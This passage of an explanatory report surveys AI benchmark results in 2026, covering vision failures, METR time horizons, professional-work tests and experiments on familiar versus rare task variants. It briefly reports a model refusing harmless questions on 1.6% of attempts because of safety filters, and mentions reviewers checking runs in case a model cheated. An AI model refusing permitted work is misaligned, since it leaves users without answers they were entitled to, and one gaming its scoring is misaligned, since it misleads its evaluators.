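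Factors other than ability also lowered some scores. Safety filters caused Claude Opus 5.5 to decline harmless questions on 1.6% of its attempts. Counting its refusals and unfinished answers as correct would raise its strict score from 63.0% to 67.4%. Wrong answers still made up 95% of all failures.

### How people did on the same questions

A person working alone with a pencil was right 90.8% of the time on the 136 seeds in the final test. Twelve of the 18 models scored higher on one attempt, even though the test was built from things people find easy. However, the models' scores also cover the variants, while people saw only the seeds.

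The 90.8% probably overstates people's accuracy a little. Kelly and colleagues kept a seed only if at least three of its four solvers got it right, and some seeds will have passed because their solvers were lucky. On all 315 candidates, people scored 80.3%. The reviewer who checked their answers attributed 244 of the 248 mistakes to the solver rather than the question. For example, three of the four people asked to list the capital letters in a sentence missed one or added one.

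A majority vote of the four human solvers would score 100%, but only because the selection rule removed every seed that fewer than three of them got right.

Nobody measured how consistent people are over repeated attempts. If a person had an independent 90.8% chance on each of 16 attempts, they would get all 16 right about 21% of the time. People's errors surely cluster too, so the true figure is probably higher, but this data can't show whether it is above or below GPT-6.2 Astra's 92.4%. The test can therefore rank models by reliability, but it can't support the common view that people are more reliable than models at simple things.

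### The reversed order of difficulty

Kelly and colleagues also compared which kinds of question people and models got wrong. People were least accurate on mathematical and step-by-step questions (76%) and most accurate on vision (84%). The models averaged 98% on the mathematical questions and 83% on vision. Across 19 of the skills, the rank correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. Logical deduction was the hardest skill for people, but models nearly always got it right. Counting objects and reading text in pictures were among the easiest for people and the hardest for models.

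This is the pattern Moravec described, but part of it could be a selection effect of the kind that worried Narayanan, because every seed had to defeat some model. Models were already very good at simple arithmetic and logic by mid-2026, so a writer who needed a logic question that some model would fail probably had to make it long or fiddly, and people make mistakes on fiddly questions too. In the vision categories, a picture of a bunch of keys might be enough to make a model fail. If so, people did worse on logic partly because writers had to make the logic questions harder.

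The models' weakness in vision is harder to explain away. Sixteen of the 18 models came out after Kelly and colleagues had finished collecting questions, so nobody chose the questions to defeat those 16. Seeds were also about as hard for these models as variants. They may have inherited weaknesses from their predecessors on the panel, but the weaknesses would still be real.

The two sets of scores also come from different questions. Because the human scores cover all 315 candidate seeds and the model scores cover only the 136 that survived, Kelly and colleagues compare the order of the categories, not the size of the gaps. The five panel models did show the same order across all 315 seeds.

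Within the final test, whether people miss a question barely helps to predict whether models will. Models got 89% right on seeds that all four people had solved and 93% on seeds that one person had missed. One person's careless mistake can move a seed from one group to the other, so this is weak evidence that models do better on the individual questions people find harder. It does suggest that asking a few people is a poor way to find the questions a model will fail.

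### Why pictures cause most of the errors

About 73% of the wrong answers came from misperceiving an image. The biggest causes were misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of all wrong answers) and miscounting (23%). 16% of the failed cases involved something partly hidden or overlapping. Many wrong answers were close, and more than half of the counting errors were off by one or had a single wrong element.

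Claude Fable 5.2, which was itself one of the models tested, assigned these labels. Gemini 4 Carbon relabelled the same failures and chose the same cause 84% of the time. The 73% should be compared with 58%, the share of questions that contain images, because that is the share of errors we would expect on those questions if errors were spread evenly. Scores give a cleaner comparison. On the strict measure, the top nine models scored between 83% and 97% on text-only families and between 64% and 89% on families with images.

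Extra reasoning hardly helped with the pictures. Gemini 4 Carbon has a setting that controls how much reasoning text it generates before answering. The table gives its strict scores at the low setting, where it averaged 29 tokens of reasoning, and at the high setting, where it averaged 6,616.

| Type of question | Low reasoning | High reasoning | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical and step-by-step | 55.1% | 97.5% | 42.4 |
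| Vision | 66.8% | 69.9% | 3.1 |

The way these models process images suggests a reason. The encoder finishes converting a picture into numbers before the model starts reasoning, and reasoning only adds text. When a model sorts a list, it can use that text to store intermediate results it needs later, so writing more improves its accuracy. When it counts keys on a ring, the difficult part is seeing where one key ends and the next begins. If the encoder's numbers don't make that clear, writing more about the picture won't help. The results fit this explanation, but they would look much the same if the numbers contained the detail and the model had never learned to use it.

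*Cognitive Dark Matter* (Mineault, Griffiths and Escola, 2026) attributes the jagged profile to gaps in training data. It argues that models do well where data and tests are plentiful, and it lists visual perception among the abilities that AI has largely mastered. That is hard to reconcile with a test where most errors are perceptual, unless perception covers several different abilities. The classification it uses does put scene understanding and visual attention a tier lower, with only partial progress. Millions of captions name the things in a photograph, but few give the number of keys on a ring or the route of a tangled cable. A lack of such data could explain why models recognise keys well but count them badly.

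The gap is closing quickly, whatever its cause. On the strict score for vision, GPT-6 Astra scored 73.9% and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 90.2%. Claude Fable rose from 30.5% to 62.4% between versions 5.1 and 5.2. GPT-6.2 Astra is now about as reliable on vision as on spatial and verbal reasoning, and is clearly better only on the mathematical questions. In a benchmark from Epoch AI, models identify the assembly mistake in a photograph of partly built IKEA furniture. The best model got 28% right in November 2025, and GPT-6 Astra got about 80% in September 2026, according to gen-ai.news' *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now tell you exactly where you screwed up* (2026).

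### Tasks that need more than a glance

Models do far worse when a task requires close inspection of a whole picture. Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *An Exam for Active Observers*, introduced a benchmark called ActiveVision in July 2026. It has 17 tasks, with five pictures for each, and the tasks fall into three groups:

- scanning a whole picture, for example to count the closed loops in a tangle of rope
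- following a path, such as a chain of arrows or a route through a maze
- comparing details, such as finding which outlines differ between two panels.

A program first draws each picture from random shapes and curves, so the right answer is known exactly. An image generator then redraws it as a realistic photograph, for instance by turning the curves into ropes on driftwood or the regions into fields seen from the air. The shapes are so irregular that an observer who wrote a short description of the picture and worked only from that would lose the details needed for the answer.

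Three people averaged 96.1%, taking about 34 seconds per picture. The best model, GPT-5.5, got nine of the 85 right, or 10.6%, and scored zero on 11 of the 17 tasks. Claude Fable 5 got three right. GPT-5.5 got two right without seeing the pictures, so some of these correct answers may have been lucky guesses.

Answers had to match exactly, so a count of 19 instead of 20 scored zero. This rule exaggerates the gap on some tasks, but most errors were not near misses. Models left out a larger share of objects as the number of objects grew. On three path-following tasks, they usually went wrong within the first two steps and never completed a path of six or more steps. When asked to name the differences between two panels, models often reported too few. At its three highest reasoning settings, GPT-5.5 missed every real difference and reported no false ones, the same result as always answering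 "none".

More reasoning helped about as little as it did with the vision questions in *Humanity's First Exam*. Moving GPT-5.5 from no reasoning to the maximum multiplied the cost per picture by nearly 100 and raised its score from 2.4% to 10.6%.

Letting models write and run their own image-processing code helped much more.

| Model | Without tools | With its own code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.5% | 50.6% |
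| GPT-5.5 | 10.6% | 37.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.4% | 24.7% |

The models did best where a program could measure two shapes and compare them. They were much worse at following paths, and none of them correctly counted the loops in any tangle. Each picture took 12 to 15 minutes and cost between $2.74 and $7.63.

The code often failed because the pictures looked real. One program, which separated objects by colour, confused a network of beads and strands with the cracks between cobblestones, and the model answered 12 instead of 10. Another treated a shadow on a hedge as a gap in a maze. The model then looked at a picture of the route, which cut through the hedge, and accepted it. Zhang and colleagues argue that code can't fully replace good vision, because a model with poor vision can't detect when its code has gone wrong.

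### Whether the cause is looking only once

People move their eyes several times a second and decide where to look next partly from what they have just seen. A person following a rope looks along it, loses it at a crossing, goes back and tries again. Zhang and colleagues call this active observation and suggest that it is a large part of what language models are missing. A language model usually works from a single encoding of the picture and can't go back for a closer view.

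Their results don't establish that. All six models failed, so there was no successful model to compare them with, let alone one that differed only in being able to look again. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a model that encodes a picture only once may still be able to observe it actively. As it writes out its reasoning, it can give more weight to different image tokens at each step, which might work a bit like moving one's eyes around a photograph. They treat the benchmark as a test of what models do, not how they are built.

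Several other explanations predict the same scores. The encoder may blur fine lines so badly that the model cannot read a crossing however often it returns to it. Models may have had almost no training on tracing ropes. They may also be bad at keeping a running count, which would lower their scores even with perfect vision.

The coding experiment is some evidence against the simplest version of the explanation. With tools, models could crop and enlarge any part of a picture, and they opened images 18 to 26 times per item on average. Claude Opus 4.8 opened them most often and scored lowest. Looking again is evidently not enough if the model looks in the wrong place or misreads what it sees.

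*3DHarnessBench* (2026) separates those two problems. Models write code to reproduce a three-dimensional object, and in one version they have to choose which views of it to inspect. Gemini 3.1 Pro did substantially better when it received views that Claude Fable 5 had chosen, so a good part of its trouble was not knowing where to look. A weaker model, MiniMax M3, also had difficulty using good views when it got them. This comparison covered only ten objects, but it is closer to the ideal experiment because it changes the views and keeps the model the same. It also makes it harder to treat active observation as a single ability, since Claude Fable 5 chose good views here but got only three ActiveVision pictures right without tools.

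An earlier test, *ActiView* (2024), also required models to control what they look at. It restricted 27 models to part of an image at a time, so they had to zoom or move to answer a question. It found that performance depended a lot on how well a model could combine several images, which is a different skill from choosing where to look.

Training could settle part of the question. The program behind ActiveVision can generate unlimited pictures, each with an exact answer, so the tasks are close to ideal for reinforcement learning by Wei's and Karpathy's conditions. If a model of the usual design learned to trace ropes well with enough practice, encoding the picture only once would not be the main obstacle. If it stayed near 10% despite heavy training, the design would be much more likely to be the cause.

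There appear to be no published ActiveVision scores for models released since the summer, such as GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, so GPT-5.5's 10.6% is a poor guide to how well models do in December 2026. On the strict score in *Humanity's First Exam*, GPT-5.5 scored 51.7% and GPT-6.2 Astra 92.4%, although GPT-5.5 was one of the panel models used to select the questions, which would have lowered its score. The newer models have probably improved on ActiveVision too, but the pictures in *Humanity's First Exam* are much easier, so we can't tell from its scores by how much.

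### Simple tasks from economics laboratories

To study how hard people work for pay, economists give volunteers simple, dull jobs such as counting the zeros in a table. They didn't design these jobs to be hard for machines. Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) worried that participants in online experiments could get a chatbot to do the work, so in *Artificial Effort* they gave eight of these jobs to 23 models as screenshots, 20 times each.

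| Task | Average accuracy of 23 models |
|---|---|
| Add three numbers of up to three digits | 100% |
| Find the two numbers in a 4 × 4 grid that add up to 10 | 97.6% |
| Turn seven digits into letters using a key | 94.1% |
| Continue a number sequence | 90.0% |
| Copy 12 distorted letters and digits | 77.4% |
| Copy nine symbols, including spaces | 37.0% |
| Count the zeros in a table of 150 digits | 27.2% |
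| Solve a 6 × 6 sudoku | 25.0% |

The gap between addition and counting zeros looks like the reversal in *Humanity's First Exam*, but here the search for model failures can't have caused it. Both tasks used pictures of digits, so the models' trouble can't simply be an inability to read digits in an image. But an addition problem has at most nine digits, while the table has 150, and the model has to find each one and count it once.

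Sudoku doesn't fit Moravec's pattern, because it is a formal, easily checked puzzle and yet had the lowest score of all. The time and length limits may partly explain the low score. Belotti and colleagues marked an answer wrong if it took more than 120 seconds or 2,048 tokens, including the model's reasoning, and a sudoku can easily need more than that. Gemini 4 Carbon's high setting used three times that token limit on an average question in *Humanity's First Exam*.

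Results also varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. Gemini 3.1 Pro counted the zeros correctly 85% of the time, and GPT-5.2 solved 85% of the sudokus. Belotti and colleagues did not give the tasks to people, so there is no human baseline for either figure. Counting 150 digits is easy to understand, but people lose their place too, and economists chose the task because it is tedious.

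## Longer and less defined work

Counting the zeros in a table takes a person a few minutes at most, but paid work often takes hours or days, and somebody has to decide whether the result is good enough. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares tasks of very different sizes by timing skilled people on them. A model's time horizon is the time skilled people need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. If human effort is a good guide to how hard a task is for a model, tasks that take people equally long should be about equally hard for the model, even in different fields.

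### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method with about 170 tasks, most of them from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The tasks took people from one second to 16 hours.

According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR first pays professionals with about five years' relevant experience to do each task as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the model. The length of the task is the geometric mean of their successful times. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4), or two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half.

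The model then makes six attempts at each task. Software scores most of them, and reviewers check suspicious runs in case the model cheated. Finally, METR fits a curve to the results:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂h − log₂t)))

Here P is the chance of success, t is the time a person takes to do the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and P is 50%. The formula is close to the Rasch model that test designers use, except that it uses human time instead of a difficulty estimated from the answers.

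GPT-5, from August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On METR's tasks, β averages roughly 0.6 across models, so doubling the length of a task multiplies the odds of success by e^−0.6, or 0.55. With that slope, the curve for GPT-5 would look like this:

| Time a skilled person takes | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 17 minutes | 86% |
| 34 minutes | 77% |
| 1 hour 9 minutes | 65% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
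| 4 hours 34 minutes | 35% |
| 9 hours 8 minutes | 23% |

METR also publishes the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. On this curve, that length is about a fifth of the 50% horizon, or 28 minutes for GPT-5.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long a model can work alone. When a model succeeds, it usually finishes several times faster than a person would. The model's even chance of success at two hours is an average across tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The time a task takes a person is therefore a decent predictor of how a model will do on a batch of such tasks, but a poor one for any single task.

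### Why length predicts difficulty within a field

Longer tasks usually have more steps, and one uncorrected mistake can ruin the result. METR also leaves out work that is long only because it is repetitive, so it would count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complicated program, where each fix exposes another bug that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

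Suppose a model has the same risk of making a fatal mistake for each minute a task would take a person. If it succeeds half the time on two-hour tasks, it should succeed 71% of the time on one-hour tasks (the square root of a half) and 25% of the time on four-hour tasks. The philosopher Toby Ord has pointed out that this reasoning gives an exponential curve rather than the logistic curve METR uses. It would also put the 80% horizon at about a third of the 50% horizon, whereas the fitted curves put it closer to a fifth. Actual success rates therefore change more gradually with task length than a constant risk would imply, as we would expect if tasks of the same length vary a lot in difficulty, which GPT-5's results suggest they do.

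A task's length doesn't predict its difficulty when the extra length adds no steps. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* gives the example of answering questions about videos. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly for videos under two minutes and 67.4% for those of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that trend would put its time horizon above 1,000 minutes, but that figure is meaningless because a question about a long video may need no more work than one about a short video. Price can also fail to predict difficulty. On a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, OpenAI's o1 did about as well on expensive jobs as on cheap ones, although clients presumably pay more for work that takes longer. METR has no explanation for this.

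Even for software, difficulty for AI rises unevenly with the time a task takes people. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 models on 228 tasks and estimated this relationship from the data. Difficulty barely increased between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, but rose steadily for shorter and longer tasks. Equal steps on METR's chart may therefore represent different amounts of progress. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

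### A minute of clicking and an hour of programming

In July 2025 METR applied the method to nine existing benchmarks from several fields. Models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes on programming, competition maths and graduate-level science questions. Their horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter on visual computer use, such as changing a setting or filling in a spreadsheet by looking at the screen and clicking.

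The estimate for computer use is rough. METR had only overall scores for the main benchmark, OSWorld, so it had to assume that success fell with task length as it did for software. It took human times from recorded demonstrations and lengthened them because people completed only 72% of the tasks. But these approximations would have to be very inaccurate to produce a 40-fold gap. OSWorld's creators traced 75% of the failures they examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. Clicking errors can't fully explain the short horizons, because models also had short horizons on WebArena, where they could read a web page's underlying text and didn't need to find buttons by sight.

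Human effort is a fairly good predictor of how hard tasks are for models only when the tasks call on similar skills. Within programming, models tend to fail at the tasks that take people longer, which is nearly the opposite of what the broad version of Moravec's paradox predicts. The difference between programming and clicking is much more like the contrast Moravec described. A person can find and press a button without thinking, and the time this takes doesn't reflect how much visual processing it requires.

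The gap was temporary, however. METR found that time horizons for computer use doubled about as fast as those for software but lagged by roughly two years. In March 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-5.4 scored 75% on a revised version of OSWorld, a little above the 72% that people had scored on the original. Other fields progressed at different speeds. Time horizons on one set of competition maths problems doubled about every three months, while Tesla's driving software took about 20 months to double the distance between failures.

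### From one hour to 27

In March 2025 the best models had a horizon of about an hour on METR's tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found in November 2026 that public models could reach a horizon of 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The paper estimates that horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months, or increasing tenfold each year. In the original study, the long-run doubling time was seven months, or slightly more than a threefold increase each year.

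The increase from one hour to 27 over those 20 months is a doubling every 4.2 months, close to the 3.6-month estimate, though the two horizons come from different sets of tasks. METR needed the new tasks because its old ones had become too easy, and in May it had warned that any horizon above 16 hours was unreliable. Adding harder tasks takes a lot of specialists' time. Timing two people on each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would require 3,200 hours of work.

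Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where companies can easily check answers and have focused their training. It found no speedup on a test of unusual machine-learning problems that models had to solve without outside tools, but it had only about a year of earlier results for that test, which may be too little to detect a change.

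METR's tasks include the seven AI research problems in RE-Bench. In one, participants have to speed up a program that runs on a graphics chip. In another, they use small experiments to predict the best settings for a large training run. METR gave 61 experts eight hours each on a problem, and some attempted more than one. Agents from 2024 did far better than experts in two hours, but the experts were slightly ahead with eight hours and far ahead with 32.

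The human figure for 32 hours was the best result from several separate eight-hour attempts, not what one expert could achieve in a 32-hour project. Still, the agents of 2024 tended to find a quick improvement and then get stuck, while experts kept learning about the problem during the day. By November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually matched or beat the skilled people tested on METR's coding and optimisation tasks. The 2024 results are therefore no longer good evidence that people have a lasting advantage on day-long projects.

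### How wrong the horizons could be

METR's horizon estimates have wide margins of error. In January 2026 one of the original authors wrote for METR (2026) that the measurements had historically been uncertain by a factor of about two in each direction. For Claude Opus 4.5, the estimate was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The interval was so wide partly because the model could already do most of the available tasks. Later that month METR (2026) enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that took people at least eight hours from 14 to 31.

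The human times are another source of error. METR usually has only a few attempts at each task, and for some tasks it relies on an estimate because nobody it hired succeeded. It also ignores failed attempts, so if one person finishes in three hours and another gives up after six, it records three hours. METR does this because people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task's difficulty, but leaving out every failure probably makes hard tasks look shorter than they are.

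ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, estimated how much these choices matter. Taking failed attempts into account raised horizons by 28% to 47%. If the people METR timed were systematically faster or slower than others, by about as much as people typically differ, horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere between 12 and 62 hours.

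The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If everyone METR timed had worked at half speed, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the ratio of one model's horizon to another's would stay the same, and so would the doubling time. The doubling time would be wrong only if the errors were larger for long tasks than for short ones. That could happen if METR had given the hardest tasks to its strongest people, which ErnestScribbler couldn't test without more data. The METR author raised a similar concern, that nobody had timed most of the longest tasks.

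The choice of statistical model now matters more too. In March, METR corrected a mistake in a setting meant to keep the fitted curve from taking extreme shapes. METR (2026) reported that the correction lowered the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on those of older models. It therefore slightly lowered the estimated speed of progress.

None of these errors is nearly large enough to explain an increase from one hour to 27, so the rise on this kind of task is hard to dispute. But they make it pointless to rank two models whose horizons differ by 20%.

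The curve is also a poor guide to the reliability many jobs require. If the slope in the GPT-5 example held for a model with a 27-hour horizon, the model would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about five and a half hours and 98% on tasks of about 18 minutes. METR doesn't consider its method precise enough to measure 98% reliability, which would require hundreds of varied short tasks and almost no scoring mistakes. If 2% of the tasks were broken, even a perfect model could never reach 99%, and its estimated 99% horizon would be zero.

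### Messy tasks

METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and a definite measure of success, so even the long ones are close to closed tasks. A contractor can understand them without knowing anything about the project they came from. This makes the comparison fairer, but it means the human times are those of newcomers, and someone who already knows the code would usually finish sooner. None of the tasks on the list METR reviewed in January involved going back and forth with another person.

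Kwa and colleagues tried to measure what this leaves out. They scored their longer tasks for messiness, adding a point for each of 16 features of real work that a task had. The features included mistakes that couldn't be undone, surroundings that changed while the model worked, information the model had to look for, and instructions that left the scoring unclear. The average task scored about three, and the messiest scored eight.

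Models did worse on messier tasks than the length of those tasks would predict, so a two-hour job with several of these features was harder for them than a tidy two-hour job. But models were improving at about the same rate on messy and tidy tasks. If this continued, messiness would delay progress on a given kind of work without stopping it. This evidence is limited because it covers only the bottom half of the scale. Running a department or settling a dispute between two clients might score 12 or more, and no task in the study scored that high.

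Even for ordinary programming, the scoring method can matter more than the length of the job. In August 2025, METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 jobs from real open-source projects. Its code passed the automatic tests on 38% of them, but METR's reviewers judged that none of it was ready to use without changes. The code often lacked documentation or proper tests of its own, or didn't follow the project's conventions. The automatic tests missed these faults because they checked only whether the program worked. Current models write much better code, but the result is still a useful warning about horizons based on automatic scoring. Companies can also use automatically scored tasks for training, so models may improve faster on METR's tasks than on the work those tasks are meant to represent.

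### Tasks that depend on judgement

For its November update, METR added tasks that have no automatic score. In one, models had to design a new evaluation of AI systems, and METR's researchers judged whether they would want to use it. They considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

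Rating an argument takes a person far less than 27 hours, so on these tasks the time a person needs is a bad guide to what models can do. A good evaluation has to measure something important, be difficult for the right reasons and be hard to cheat on. A computer can't check a design for those qualities, so the results fit Wei's and Karpathy's explanation.

These results don't show that models are incapable of judgement. Newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached what METR calls "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, a large improvement on "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. That grade is somewhat hard to reconcile with the finding that no design was useful, unless a design can be competent without being worth adopting. METR's own staff acted as judges, and they may have valued designs that resembled their own work. Matt Putz, who co-wrote METR's update, expects it to remain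 difficult to establish trends on tasks like these. METR can run hundreds of programming tasks and calculate a doubling time, but for evaluation design it has only a few grades from a few busy researchers.

### Two very different scores for professional work

Other researchers ask people to grade finished work when it can't be scored automatically. OpenAI introduced GDPval in September 2025, and the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI introduced the Remote Labor Index a month later. Both compare AI's work with a professional's, but their scores differ greatly.

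| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the tasks | Experienced professionals in 44 occupations | 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay |
| Typical output | Reports, spreadsheets, slides, plans | Also 3D models, animation, architectural drawings, audio and games |
| Average human time | About 7 hours | About 29 hours (median 11.5) |
| What counts as success | An expert who doesn't know which is which rates the AI's work as good as the professional's, or better | Reviewers decide that a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the freelancer's |
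| Best score at launch | 47.6% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 2.5% (Manus) |
| A later score | 83% (GPT-5.4, March 2026) | 3.75% (Claude Opus 4.5) |

The longer projects in the Remote Labor Index explain only part of this gap. Going from seven hours to 29 is about two doublings, which at METR's usual slope for software would reduce a success rate of 47.6% to about 21%, still far above 2.5%. The calculation is crude, since the two tests used different models and the slope may not apply to design work, but it suggests that most of the gap has some other cause.

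The kind of output probably matters most. A language model can produce a report or a spreadsheet by writing text and code, which it has practised extensively. To produce an animation or a set of architectural drawings, it has to operate specialised software and notice when the result looks wrong. Some of the agents in the Remote Labor Index delivered files that wouldn't open, or drew a house that changed shape from one view to the next. The few projects the agents did well mostly involved audio, images, writing or charts. Models that have trouble following a rope through a photograph are likely to struggle with checking a 3D design too.

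The tasks also differ in how much preparation has been done before the model starts. A GDPval task comes with instructions and reference files, and the model delivers one finished piece of work. The professional who wrote the task has already found out what the client wants and decided which documents are relevant, which can be a large part of the job. A GDPval score of 83% therefore doesn't mean that a model can do 83% of anyone's job. The 3.75% is also a poor measure of how much remote work AI can do, because it ignores projects that AI could mostly finish and a person could complete. That score is for a model from November 2025, and AI has improved greatly since then.

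The strictness of the grading can change a score just as much. For *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues (2026) gave three models 615 questions from business-school cases. The tasks included valuing a luxury carmaker and deciding whether a hospital should promote an excellent doctor who works badly with colleagues. The researchers turned each instructor's solution into a checklist, which a language model used to grade the answers.

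| Model | Share of checklist met | Answers that met the whole checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 88.4% | 49.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.2% | 47.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81.6% | 32.0% |

Both columns describe the same answers. If a checklist had six separate points and a model had an 88.4% chance of meeting each, it would meet all six only 48% of the time. The higher score is more relevant for a first draft, while the lower score matters more if leaving out any point would be a serious problem. Patel and colleagues note, however, that many instructors would accept an answer that missed one.

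The models also scored about the same on subjective and objective questions. This may not show that they can handle work that requires judgement, because the case already contains the relevant facts and the checklist measures whether an answer mentions what the instructor mentioned, rather than whether the advice is wise. A model trained on a lot of writing about business could score well on the checklist and still be a poor source of advice for a hospital.

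### Work inside AI companies

Tasks from people's own work are a harder test of models, because nobody designed them as tests. Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its staff's work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that rank highest on Epoch's general index of AI capabilities.

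OpenAI has also found that its models do worse on jobs its employees give them than on METR's original tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues from such data that forecasters have badly overestimated what AI can do. By Naam's figures, a model completes internal tasks 80% of the time when they are about 12 minutes long at OpenAI and nine minutes long at Google. The task lengths extrapolated from the same models' benchmark scores were, respectively, 33 and 41 times as long as the companies' own figures.

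Those extrapolated horizons come from converting a general index of benchmark scores into hours, not from METR's measurements, and the conversion adds an error of unknown size. A rougher comparison avoids the index. With the usual slope, METR's measured 27 hours at 50% success becomes about five and a half hours at 80%, still about 27 times as long as 12 minutes. The models and dates don't match exactly, but better matching is unlikely to eliminate a gap that large.

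It may reflect the jobs as much as the models, however. Employees can ask for impossible things or leave out facts that only they know. METR removes tasks like that when it finds them. If a quarter of a company's jobs at every length were impossible as described, even a perfect worker would complete at most 75% of them and so would have no 80% horizon. A fairer comparison would measure how many of the same written requests skilled people from outside the company could complete without asking questions.

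## Experiments that change one feature of a task

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index differ in length, type of output and grading, so their very different scores can't show which of these gives models trouble. Comparisons between existing tasks usually have this problem. To isolate a cause, a researcher can take a task that models do well, change only one property and compare the scores. If accuracy falls, the change is responsible.

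Changing one feature may also make the task harder for everyone, so the ideal experiment tests people on both versions too. Suppose a change lowers models' accuracy from 95% to 60% and people's from 95% to 85%. Ten of the 35 points the models lost may be due to the task being harder for everyone, and only the other 25 need an explanation specific to machines. Experiments on vision usually include people, but many experiments on language models don't.

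### Common and rare versions of the same task

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "Stay here!" becomes "Fgnl urer!". Decoding takes the same skill whatever the shift, but some shifts are much more common online. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, a 2024 paper on these ciphers, notes that internet forums use 13 to hide spoilers, while 1 and 3 often appear in tutorials.

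McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, tested GPT-4 on 100 ordinary sentences in each of the 25 possible shift ciphers, always telling it the shift. It decoded 82% of them with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, but only 2% with a shift of 2. Its wrong answers were often fluent sentences. For example, it decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning," written with a shift of 12, as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

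In a sorting experiment, GPT-4 put 80% of word lists into alphabetical order correctly, but only 32% into reverse alphabetical order, which is mentioned about 150 times less often in web text. Sorting numbers served as a control, because ascending and descending order are about equally common. GPT-4 scored 82% for ascending order and 80% for descending order, so the reversal itself does not explain the low score on words.

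The answer's own probability mattered too. With a shift of 13, GPT-4 decoded 51% of ordinary sentences but only 13% of improbable strings of words. Bayes's rule suggests why:

P(answer | cipher text) ∝ P(cipher text | answer) × P(answer)

For a perfect decoder, the first term on the right is zero for every wrong answer, so the second term makes no difference. If a model decodes imprecisely, the letters might favour the right sentence over a wrong one by only 10 to 1. If the wrong sentence is 100 times as common in ordinary text, it then comes out 10 times as probable as the right one.

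Training models to reason at length has reduced these effects. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests on OpenAI's o1. GPT-4 had correctly formed 76% of acronyms from the first letters of words and 3% from the second letters, while o1 scored 100% and 99.9%. But o1 still used far more tokens on the rarer second-letter version, and the gap in accuracy returned on harder tasks, such as sorting words that all begin with *i*. On the cipher, o1's accuracy ranged from 92% for the most likely answers to 47% for the least likely.

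### Counting in nines

In base nine, the digits stop at 8 and nine is written 10. To add 27 and 62, we first add 7 and 2, which makes nine, so we write 0 and carry 1. Then 2 + 6 + 1 makes nine again, so the answer is 100, not 89 as in base ten. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4 on 1,000 two-digit sums in each of five bases. They also tried giving the model worked examples first.

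| Base | No examples | 16 worked examples |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 60.2% | 99.9% |
| 9 | 38.6% | 88.4% |
| 10 | 98.2% | 99.9% |
| 11 | 56.5% | 86.9% |
| 16 | 74.0% | 88.7% |

GPT-4 could usually name the next number in each base, so it hadn't simply missed the instruction. Without worked examples, it did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, even though 9 and 11 are closer to ten. But adding examples recovered most of the lost accuracy, so GPT-4 could follow the general procedure fairly well with a demonstration.

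### The same programs in obscure languages

The newest test of familiarity, *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026), gave models 80 short problems, such as checking whether brackets match, to solve in Python and in five programming languages that hardly anyone uses. The best models solved all 80 in Python, but no model solved more than nine in any of the other languages, even with documentation and a few rounds of error messages. One of those languages, Brainfuck, has only eight commands, each a single symbol, so even a simple program needs many small steps.

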